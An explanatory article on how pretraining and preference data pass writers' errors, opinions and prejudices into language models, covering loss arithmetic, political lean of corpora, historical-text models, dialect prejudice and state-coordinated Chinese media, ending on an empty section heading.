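# Whose Judgments Language Models Learn from Found Text

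## How found text becomes a training target

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the model learns to predict found text, meaning web pages, books, forum threads and other writing that people produced for their own purposes and somebody later collected. The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model to behave like an assistant, using material meant for that purpose, such as example answers and comparisons between answers.

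People write found text for their own purposes, such as posting about a holiday or filing a patent, not to label data for a model. Training still uses each word as the right answer to a small prediction problem, so the model also learns from the writer's errors, opinions and omissions. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call these writers "data subjects" and note that many of them don't know they are contributing. Other people add their judgments later, when curators decide which text goes into the corpus, the whole collection used in a training stage, and annotators write or rate examples for post-training.

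### From a document to a loss

Training starts by cutting a document into tokens, which are whole common words and fragments of rarer ones. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the usual way of building the token list, which is to start with single characters, add the most frequent adjacent pair as a new unit, and repeat until the list reaches a chosen size. Because the list depends on the corpus, words from a language that rarely appears there are split into many short pieces.

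The model then works through the document from left to right. At each position it computes a score for every token on the list, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the fragment "So long and thanks for". Their imaginary model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss at this position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the author wrote:

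loss = −log p(author's next token | all preceding tokens)

The author wrote "all", so the loss is 0.82 (using natural logarithms, as throughout). If the author had written "that", the loss would have been 2.53. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of text. At the next position, the model again receives the author's actual words as context, regardless of what it predicted.

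When researchers call the next word "correct", they mean only that it is the word written in the text. Jurafsky and Martin call it "the correct answer" and describe the text as "its own supervision". *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), a study of this training objective, uses "ground-truth token" for a token that the dataset alone determines. Training raises the probability of the written token, which lowers the probabilities of the others because they must all add up to 1, even though nobody marked the others as wrong. Jurafsky and Martin point out, when they discuss false output, that this kind of training has no way to enforce that a text is true.

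### Why the best-fitting model reproduces the corpus's proportions

Suppose that the sentence "The capital of Australia is ..." appears in 1,000 documents. In 700 of them it ends with "Sydney", which is an error, and in 300 with "Canberra", which is correct. Treat each city as a single token and ignore, for the moment, whatever comes before the sentence. If the model gives Sydney probability p and Canberra 1 − p, its average loss over the 1,000 documents is

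−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

| Probability given to "Sydney" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest when p, the probability the model gives Sydney, is exactly 0.7. During gradient descent, each of the 700 Sydney documents raises Sydney's score in proportion to 1 − p, and each of the 300 Canberra documents lowers it in proportion to p. These effects cancel when 700(1 − p) = 300p. A model that started with a probability of 0.99 on Canberra, the right answer, would have more than five times the minimum loss, and training on these documents would move it towards the wrong answer.

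The same holds for any corpus. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) includes a short proof that the expected loss is the sum of two quantities. The first is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the corpus's probabilities and the model's, and is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The best possible model therefore reproduces the corpus's conditional frequencies, meaning how often each token follows each context. Neither quantity depends on whether the text is correct about where Australia's parliament sits. Even the best model has some loss, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) puts the minimum for real text at the text's conditional entropy, which in the example is the 0.61 in the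 table.

In real documents, other text comes before the sentence, and that text affects the prediction. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 documents are forum posts, 540 of which have Sydney, and 400 are reference pages, 160 of which do. The total is still 700, but the best-fitting model now gives Sydney a probability of 0.9 after forum text and 0.4 after reference text, and 0.7 is only the average across all 1,000. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) formalises training data this way, as a set of distinct contexts, each with its own distribution over next tokens.

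An actual model does not reach the optimum either. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the reasons: imperfect optimisation, finite data, and limits on what the model can express. Long passages seldom recur word for word, so a model cannot keep a tally for each one. It has to generalise across similar passages, and the formula does not specify which passages count as similar. There is also some reason to expect the errors to favour what is already common. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of product recommendation by transformers, the standard architecture for language models. It showed that small differences in frequency can grow into disproportionate exposure for whatever is already popular. The setting is online shopping and streaming, so this is only a hint about sentences on Australia.

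The answer a user sees also depends on how the system picks a token from the probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token, a split of 0.7 for Sydney and 0.3 for Canberra produces Sydney every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, Canberra appears in three answers out of ten. Many systems use a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, Sydney's share rises to about 0.84, and at 0.1 it exceeds 0.999. A correct answer that is in the minority in the corpus can therefore almost disappear from the output, even though the model has learned its share accurately.

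### Demonstrations and preference data

A base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train models on curated demonstrations, which are example answers that somebody commissioned or selected to show the model how to respond.

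The loss stays the same when developers train a model on demonstrations. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in the post-training chapter of an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* that developers treat the demonstrations as additional training text. They still call this training "supervised" because each instruction comes with a right answer or a suitable response. If an annotator writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the loss on the last token is −log p(Canberra), just as it was for the 300 documents.

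A few settings around the formula change for demonstrations. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers mask the user's side of the exchange, so that only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss. The model is therefore not trained to predict a user's question that begins "Since Sydney is the capital of Australia", as it would be if the question appeared on a web page. The training steps are also smaller. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate fell from 0.0003 in pretraining to 0.00001 for demonstrations. Demonstrations also require far less text. Around a million prompts are enough for an excellent result, while pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens. These settings determine which words count and how strongly, but demonstrations differ from found text because somebody chose the words as a good answer.

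"Somebody chose" can describe very different amounts of human involvement. Volunteers wrote 204,000 of the examples in Aya, a multilingual collection, and those are demonstrations in the fullest sense. More often, Jurafsky and Martin report, developers use templates to turn existing datasets into demonstrations. In other cases a language model writes the answers, as with most of the million or so demonstrations behind Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. With templates and model-written answers, a person may have approved only the template or prompt, without anyone reading the particular answer.

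Preference data works differently. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and they usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. Suppose annotators compare a Sydney answer with a Canberra answer 1,000 times and pick Sydney in 700. The best-fitting gap between the scores is then log(700/300), about 0.85, and the formula returns a probability of 0.7 for Sydney. The reward model thus reproduces the proportions of verdicts on answers, much as pretraining reproduces the proportions of words. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the gap between scores, and ranking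 Sydney above Melbourne doesn't mean that either is right. Annotators also need less knowledge to compare answers than to write demonstrations. As Jurafsky and Martin put it, one simply has to "have an opinion about the end result".

In the final step, the language model generates answers and developers adjust it towards those with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Bradley–Terry models are still the conventional choice for scoring answers, though *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also trains a newer type that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it.

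Preference data can come from existing websites as well as from hired annotators. Researchers have turned votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange into preference pairs, with the original post as the prompt and the replies as competing answers. The voters, like people who write web pages, were not trying to produce training data.

### Three senses in which text carries a judgment

The training loss does not depend on why a sentence is in the data. Saying that a model learns "the judgments in its data" therefore groups together several acts, usually by different people. An author may have asserted the judgment as true or right. A curator may have selected the text that contains it. Or someone, such as an annotator, may have endorsed it as an answer to imitate, by writing a demonstration or preferring one answer to another. Ziems and colleagues could mean any of these when they write that data is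 "never neutral", and each would need its own evidence.

| Text | Did the author assert it? | Did a curator select it? | Did anyone endorse it as a model answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum user sincerely writes that the capital is Sydney | Yes | Yes, along with the site | No |
| A schoolboy in a novel answers "Sydney" in class | No | Yes, along with the book | No |
| A fact-checking page quotes the claim in order to correct it | No | Yes, along with the page | No |
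| A satirical travel guide insists on Sydney | No, it mocks the claim | Yes, along with the guide | No |
| An annotator answers "Canberra" in a demonstration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An annotator writes, on request, a debate speech for a view she rejects | No | Yes | Yes |

The first four rows all count towards the 700, which is the number of documents in which one token followed a certain context. This number is a poor guide to how many people were mistaken, and some of the documents may be copies of each other. If 400 of the 700 were copies of one blog post, removing the duplicates would leave 301 documents against 300, and the best-fitting probability would drop to about one half.

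Fiction, quotation and satire also differ in how easily a model can learn to recognize them. When the words "Many people wrongly believe that" come before the claim that Australia's capital is Sydney, the model can learn that "Sydney" is likely after such an opening and less likely elsewhere. A correction in the next sentence comes too late to affect the prediction of the word it corrects, though the model does learn that corrections tend to follow such claims. Satire is harder to recognize because the clue may be the publication's reputation rather than anything in the text, and a corpus may well not preserve it.

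Selection usually involves little judgment about what a text says. Today's corpora, as Serrano and colleagues observe, are too large for one person to read in a lifetime, so automated filters do most of the choosing, document by document. Whoever included the novel took no position on whether the schoolboy's geography was correct. Endorsement is more deliberate because it is meant to shape how the model answers, but it doesn't require belief. The annotator could endorse the debate speech as a good response to the request without agreeing with it.

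### Representing a view without voicing it

A model can predict the novel well only if it tracks what the schoolboy believes. It needs the forum's habits to predict the forum, and both the error and the correction to predict the fact-checking page. One set of parameters holds all of this, and the context determines which part shows in the output. The base model in the example assigns Sydney a probability of 0.9 in one setting and 0.4 in another, so it is hard to say what would count as its view of the Australian capital.

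Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, whom users meet by default. On this account, a model can represent a conspiracy theorist in detail but not talk like one unless a prompt calls for it. The paper draws its evidence from models' behaviour, how training generalises, and studies of models' internals. In a shorter presentation of the work, *persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that the account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that the account is complete or will still hold for models with longer and more intensive post-training.

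This picture best fits views with an identifiable holder, but some judgments have none. Jurafsky and Martin include "The professor said that he" among their examples of what a model can learn from word prediction. A model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors with male pronouns, even if every sentence is true of the professor it describes. No author asserted that professors are men, and the association isn't the opinion of any one character whom post-training could leave unselected, since the pattern may run through novels, news reports and reference pages.

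## How authors' errors and opinions reach the model

A corpus holds only what people wrote and somebody kept, so a count of documents, such as the 700 that ended with "Sydney", does not measure how common a belief is.

Some people write far more than others. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran et al., 2026) cites figures from 2020–2021 that put internet access at 98% in Northern Europe and about 29% in Africa. It also reports that English made up over 93% of the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al., 2021) argues that internet datasets overrepresent "hegemonic viewpoints", meaning the outlook of groups that already dominate. Organisations such as state media can publish far more than any private person. People also repeat each other. Removing duplicates can reduce 400 copies of a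 blog post to one, but it doesn't remove 400 posts by people who each reworded it.

Even a sample that represented all writers equally would mislead, because people tend to mention what they think is worth mentioning. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. In the very large text collection they examined, "murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "blinked" about 390,000 times. If these counts reflected how often each event happens, people would murder about seven times as often as they blink. Opinions are presumably skewed in the same way, since someone who is content with the local bus service has little reason to post about it.

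A model can answer correctly despite reporting bias. For example, a question about how often people blink resembles the text of a physiology page, and physiology pages give the rate. Reporting bias is a bigger problem when no kind of document states the ordinary fact and the model can learn only from the exceptions.

### How context picks out a kind of author

A prompt can lead small models trained on old newspapers and books to repeat the prejudices in those texts, just as forum text made "Sydney" more likely in the earlier example. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Given the prompt "We are informed from Warsaw that", the model with 349 million parameters wrote a birth notice. Given "The Jewish question in Galicia", that model and a smaller one both continued with an antisemitic newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock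 figure of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic report and made up the statistics, with 700,000 foreign Jews in one place and 82,000 in the whole province three lines away.

The prompt named a topic without any insult, and the model continued it the way writers on that topic had. But the evidence is thin, consisting of one sample for the hostile prompt, one for the neutral prompt, and a screen over other neutral prompts. It shows that a topic can bring out the prejudice, but not how often that would happen in ordinary use.

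Users can also select a kind of author by accident. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. A historian who tested it before its release reports in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that small details in a request for a poem shifted the poem's style by decades. A request that capitalised "Discoveries" produced rhymes like Tennyson's, and more modern wording produced something closer to the 1920s.

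Putting examples in a prompt does not always make a model write in their style. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a contemporary model a few pages of Victorian prose, and its output still did not match the period's style, even though a modern corpus contains plenty of Victorian writing. Further training on period prose produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

An older experiment suggests that the same may be true of values. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues asked an early base version of GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works. Although the prompt contained the author's position in full, the summaries often replaced it with another. The model presented Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty and turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for immigration control. It made fewer changes to documents from the United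 Nations and UNESCO. The researchers attribute the changes to the large amount of American text in the corpus, which is plausible. But the study was exploratory and had no comparison model trained on other text, so it can't show whether the cause was the corpus or a 2021 model's general weakness at summarising.

### Which false answers come from authors

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known early evidence that models repeat popular mistakes. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you break a mirror. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Within a model family, larger models tended to do worse, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions with a similar form. This fits the paper's explanation that models that predict text better also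 predict common falsehoods better.

The scores are out of date because they come from models with little or none of the post-training that assistants get today. They were also somewhat harsh at the time, because Lin and colleagues, while building the test, had dropped many of the questions that GPT-3 answered correctly. They also inferred the cause from the answers, without looking for the falsehoods in the training text.

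For *HALoGEN* (2025), Ravichander and colleagues collected about 150,000 outputs from 14 models in nine domains, split them into individual claims and checked each claim automatically. Even for the best models, the share of false claims reached 86% in some domains. They then sorted the errors by their relation to the training data. In some cases, the model was wrong even though the data contained the correct fact. In others, the data contained the error, or a fact that the model used out of context. The remaining errors had no counterpart in the data. The non-existent software packages that models recommended often appeared in training corpora, but models also gave wrong colleges for US senators when the correct ones were in the data.

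A model's error comes from an author only if the error was already in the training data. A model that says Australia's capital is Sydney may be repeating a forum post, while one that says Perth has probably garbled something or made it up. Finding the Sydney claim in the data doesn't prove that the model learned it there, because trillions of words include many false sentences, some of which a model could have produced without having seen them.

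Authors can also cause errors by what they leave out. Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that a base model would make false statements even if every sentence in its corpus were true. Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Reporting bias directly affects these errors because it determines which facts appear once and which appear thousands of times.

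### Political opinions in the corpus and in the answers

Opinions have no answer key, so researchers compare the lean of the text with the lean of the model. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose to minimize overlap between the corpora. OLMo 3 has two pretraining corpora. Its developers used the second, which is smaller and more heavily filtered, for the last tenth of the computation.

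The researchers could not read whole corpora, so they sampled documents at random, each with an equal chance of selection. They took 500,000 from OLMo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from each of the others, leaving out the code and mathematics subsets, and then discarded non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and the researchers used Gemma's label when the two disagreed. "Neutral" covers both centrist writing and text with no politics, such as a recipe.

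| Corpus | Model | Documents labelled | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 7B | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 7B | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 11B | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia 12B | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |

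All four pretraining corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55. The ratios were higher in the post-training data that the researchers examined. The reliability of these ratios depends on how accurately the classifier labelled the documents. In a test on 2,923 human-labelled news articles, it correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. In 200 documents from OLMo 3's corpus, it correctly identified 81% and 89%. Because it missed a larger share of the left-leaning documents in both tests, the true ratios may be higher.

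Political text is rare, so even a low rate of classifier error can distort the counts. About 94% of the Dolma 3 sample is neutral, and if the classifier mistakenly labeled 1% of those documents left-leaning, they would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total. As a check that doesn't depend on the classifier, Ceron and colleagues counted articles from news outlets with a known political leaning. They found the same direction of imbalance in the three corpora where they could do this. The direction therefore looks fairly secure, but the exact ratios look less certain.

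These are also ratios of documents, while the training loss counts tokens, so a long essay has more influence than a short post. Left-leaning documents dwell more on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning documents on taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Some of the imbalance may therefore come from which subjects people write about rather than how many people are on each side of any one question.

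To get at particular questions, the researchers measured stances on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and environmental protection. For the models they used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each statement had six wordings and twelve sets of instructions, and they sampled every combination 30 times, for 2,160 answers per statement. A model that always supports a policy scores 1 and one that always opposes it scores −1. For the corpora, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and the score was

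corpus stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

If a corpus has 600 documents in favour of a policy and 200 against, its stance is 0.5. The researchers correlated the eight corpus scores with the eight model scores and found an average correlation of 0.88. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together across the issues, so this doesn't mean that a model agrees with its corpus 88% of the time. A model whose stances were all half as strong as its corpus's would still have a correlation of 1.

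The average correlation of 0.88 covers seven pairs of models and datasets, three of which involve post-training data. The four pretraining pairs average about 0.84, and two of those use the same OLMo 3 base model. Pythia's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93, which the researchers attribute to the number of invalid answers it gave. Each correlation is calculated from only eight points.

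There is a bigger difficulty with reading this as evidence that each model got its politics from its own corpus. The four corpora agree with each other even more closely than the models agree with them, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's stances correlate with its own corpus at r₁, and that corpus correlates with another one at r₂, then the correlation between the model and the other corpus has to lie within

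r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Falcon 2 correlates with its own corpus, RefinedWeb, at r₁ = 0.88. If RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 correlate at the average of 0.96, Falcon 2 must correlate with Dolma 3 at between 0.71 and 0.98, so it could match Dolma 3 more closely than it matches RefinedWeb. The result therefore fits the idea that models pick up the general lean of English text online at least as well as it fits the idea that each model follows its particular corpus.

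A more informative test would concentrate on the few issues where the corpora differ. The Pile and RefinedWeb differ from the two OLMo 3 corpora in the strength of their leanings on foreign policy and liberal economic policy. Pythia also breaks the pattern on migration, where its answers slightly favour restriction although documents in the Pile, like those in the other corpora, lean against it. Pythia gave so many invalid answers that it's hard to know whether this is a real exception or noise. Ceron and colleagues claim only an association, and say their results do not establish that changing the data would change the model's stances in proportion.

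### Models trained only on old text

Training a model on text by different authors is a more direct way to find out what authors contribute. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on web text instead of pre-1931 text. Differences between the two models should therefore come mostly from who wrote the text and from scanning errors in the older text.

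*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie with its web-trained twin on questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specified a kind of writer, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and a model was right if it gave the period text's answer a higher probability than any wrong or anachronistic alternative. When filling gaps in passages, the base version of Talkie was right 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%. On longer answers that had to fit a particular writer's perspective, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%. So who wrote the training text clearly matters, at least for the probabilities a model assigns. But the benchmark tests style, knowledge and inference together and doesn't isolate moral or social views.

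Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, did test such views, but only to prepare for a study of how talking to Talkie affects people. They took 12 questions from long-running American opinion surveys, on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and married women's paid work, and turned them into sentences for the model to complete. One began "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is", and the answer they used from Talkie was "unsuccessful", with the explanation that racial differences are hostile to harmony. They sampled each item 25 times and generally used the position that appeared most often. On euthanasia and on hitting children, Talkie's answers were split between the two sides.

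Talkie and GPT-5.5, a current model, took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 items. This is limited evidence that models learn old morals from old text, because the researchers had looked for contested subjects on which opinion might have moved. GPT-5.5 is also larger and has had far more post-training, and it often declined to take a side until the researchers forced a choice. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the web-trained twin would be a fairer comparison.

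They also compared Talkie's answers with early Gallup poll results, which they had for eight items. Talkie's answers matched the majority's on five. Coin flips would match at least five 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, after Talkie's text ends, so a mismatch could mean that the model misrepresents its period or that public opinion had changed. On this evidence, Talkie's moral judgments differ from a modern assistant's, but it is unclear how well they match those of people in 1930.

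A model trained on historical text probably won't match the views of the population of its period. When a historian asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. When 70 copies were asked about themselves, they overwhelmingly described themselves as men, often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist or gentleman. These are roughly the people who were published in the nineteenth century. Yakura and colleagues describe such a model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, rather than a sample of what the population believed. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals and other old reference books for the first stage of Talkie's post-training, but then had Claude, a modern model, judge its answers, which they concede made its behaviour more modern.

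There seems to be no published survey-style test of moral views for the other large historical models, TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. They tested its knowledge of 1,744 historical events and found signs that it knew fewer than 1% of those after 1913. The leaks they traced came from journals and other series that began before 1913 but continued long afterwards, which is how the Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into the training data. They point out that social values from after 1913 could have leaked in the same way and that their tests would not detect it. The Ranke-4B models, which Göttlich, Loibner and Voth present in *History LLMs*, have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, so they could be used to follow a view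 over time.

The existing evidence is mostly descriptive. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a classical Chinese model whose training text ends in 1840, reports that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, covers an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack that found serious historical distortions in Talkie. The article's headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist. These findings are unsurprising for such models, but they don't measure how closely a model's prejudices follow those of the people who wrote its training text.

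### Prejudice against dialects

Models learn some attitudes without any author having to state them. Linguists have long studied attitudes to dialect with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear the same content in different varieties of a language and rate the speaker. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for language models in 2024. They gave models pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and compared the adjectives the models predicted for the speaker. Most of the models associated the AAVE sentences with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the researchers named the speaker's race in the prompt, the adjectives were more favourable.

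Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, extended the method to ten open-weight models and added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They used 260 sentences, each in four versions, and asked about the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For every adjective they calculated

q = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | Standard American English)

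where the score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for its length. For a one-token adjective such as "risky" might be, a q of 0.7 would mean that the dialect version made the word about twice as likely.

All ten models associated African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. The models also associated the two varieties with different stereotypes, so they were not simply penalizing every non-standard variety. A language model wrote the Pidgin sentences. Two native speakers checked them, but the results for Pidgin may still partly reflect how the model writes Pidgin rather than how Nigerians do.

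Abdullah and Orji attribute the prejudice to web text in the pretraining data. That is likely, but they tested finished models and not the corpora, so how the models acquired it is uncertain. Authors may have written insults about people who speak this way, or novelists may have given dialect to characters they describe as dirty or dangerous. The association may also come from the text that tends to surround dialect online, including other people's replies. The results for Nigerian Standard English suggest that hostile statements about Nigerians can't be the whole explanation. Models preferred its speakers to speakers of Standard American English as tenants, but rated them less favorably as the relationship became more personal.

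## Institutions that shape text before it is collected

A text's named author or publisher does not always decide its content. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies send scripts to newspapers, and both party and commercial papers print them. A model trained on these articles learns the government's wording, whatever the newspapers' staff believe.

Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), ran six studies on whether such text reaches language models and changes their answers. They used two collections of what they call "state-coordinated" media: 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and shows users officially approved content.

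### Government wording in Chinese web text

The first study searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A document counted as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in a state-coordinated article. About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. The same method, applied to text from Chinese Wikipedia instead of state-coordinated articles, gave 0.13%.

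Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news domain. The ten domains with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most of the matching pages share passages with a state article but are not reprints of it. Waight and colleagues think some of the overlap comes from newspapers that have to carry the scripts, and more of it probably comes from standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet.

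Research assistants read a sample of the matched pairs and judged that at least 85.6% involved copying, either from one document to the other or from a shared source. But the method doesn't show why somebody copied. A blogger who quotes a speech to mock it also produces a match, just as the fact-checking page counted towards "Sydney". The study also covers only an open corpus, and companies keep the contents of their own corpora secret.

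The second study therefore tested commercial models for signs of memorisation. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the completion came close to the original ending. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The state phrases were harder to predict from their openings than the common ones, so the models had probably seen the wording in training rather than just completed clichés. The percentages don't measure how much state-coordinated media the models had seen, because the researchers picked phrases that a model would be likely to memorise.

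Some of the ordinary phrases that the models completed were disclaimers stating that a website had reprinted an article to share information and did not endorse it. The training loss counts the words of an article above such a disclaimer the same as any other words.

### From the training text to the answers

To find out whether state-coordinated text could change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 additional documents:

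- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese pages from CulturaX, without those that resembled state-coordinated media

After identical post-training, mostly in English, each version answered 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's answer. If the extra training had no effect, a new version should win about half of these comparisons. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles won almost 80%.

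All three corpora raised favourability, and the scripted articles raised it most. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country, and the version trained on other state-controlled news answered that the system is a hybrid.

The gap between scripted and unscripted news suggests that the scripts have an effect beyond that of the subjects they cover. But the rise with ordinary web pages means that Chinese text in general moves the model in the same direction. This may reflect what Chinese authors believe, or censorship, which no matching method can detect because a deleted post leaves no text to match.

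The win rate also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The new documents came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have the most influence. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, but the effect shrank when they did the post-training in Chinese. They present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

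The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so in the fourth study they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. The effect in the Llama experiment had been strongest in Chinese, so a commercial model with similar training data should give more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. The researchers translated the answers to hide their original language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. For 70 questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the raters chose the answer originally given in Chinese. For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, although this average combines questions on which most raters chose the Chinese answer with questions on which most chose the English one. In a separate test, language models acting as judges chose the Chinese answer 84.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude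 Opus.

This is good evidence that the language of a question affects the answer, but it doesn't show why. Chinese text could be more favourable to China even without scripts, as the ordinary web pages in the Llama experiment suggest. Post-training may also work differently across languages.

The fifth study repeated the test with prompts from real people. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The Chinese answers were again more favourable, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers worded their own questions. The study can't identify the cause either, and it didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

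The sixth study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Four models answered questions about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in that language and in English. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than the English ones. In the freest countries, they were about as favourable or slightly less so. This is some evidence against one rival explanation, that people simply write more kindly about their country in their own language, because Swedish and Estonian should then have shown the effect too.

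When the researchers asked about the United States and China instead, the pattern mostly disappeared, so these languages don't seem to make models more complimentary in general. Still, this is a correlation across 37 countries, and those with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, differ from Sweden in many other ways that could affect what people write online.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six results has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. This seems reasonable as a claim about media control in general, including censorship. The case for scripted articles in particular is weaker, because only the Llama experiment measures their effect separately, and it used a small model under artificial conditions. The main results also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, though the researchers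 report replicating the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication.

### State media in other languages

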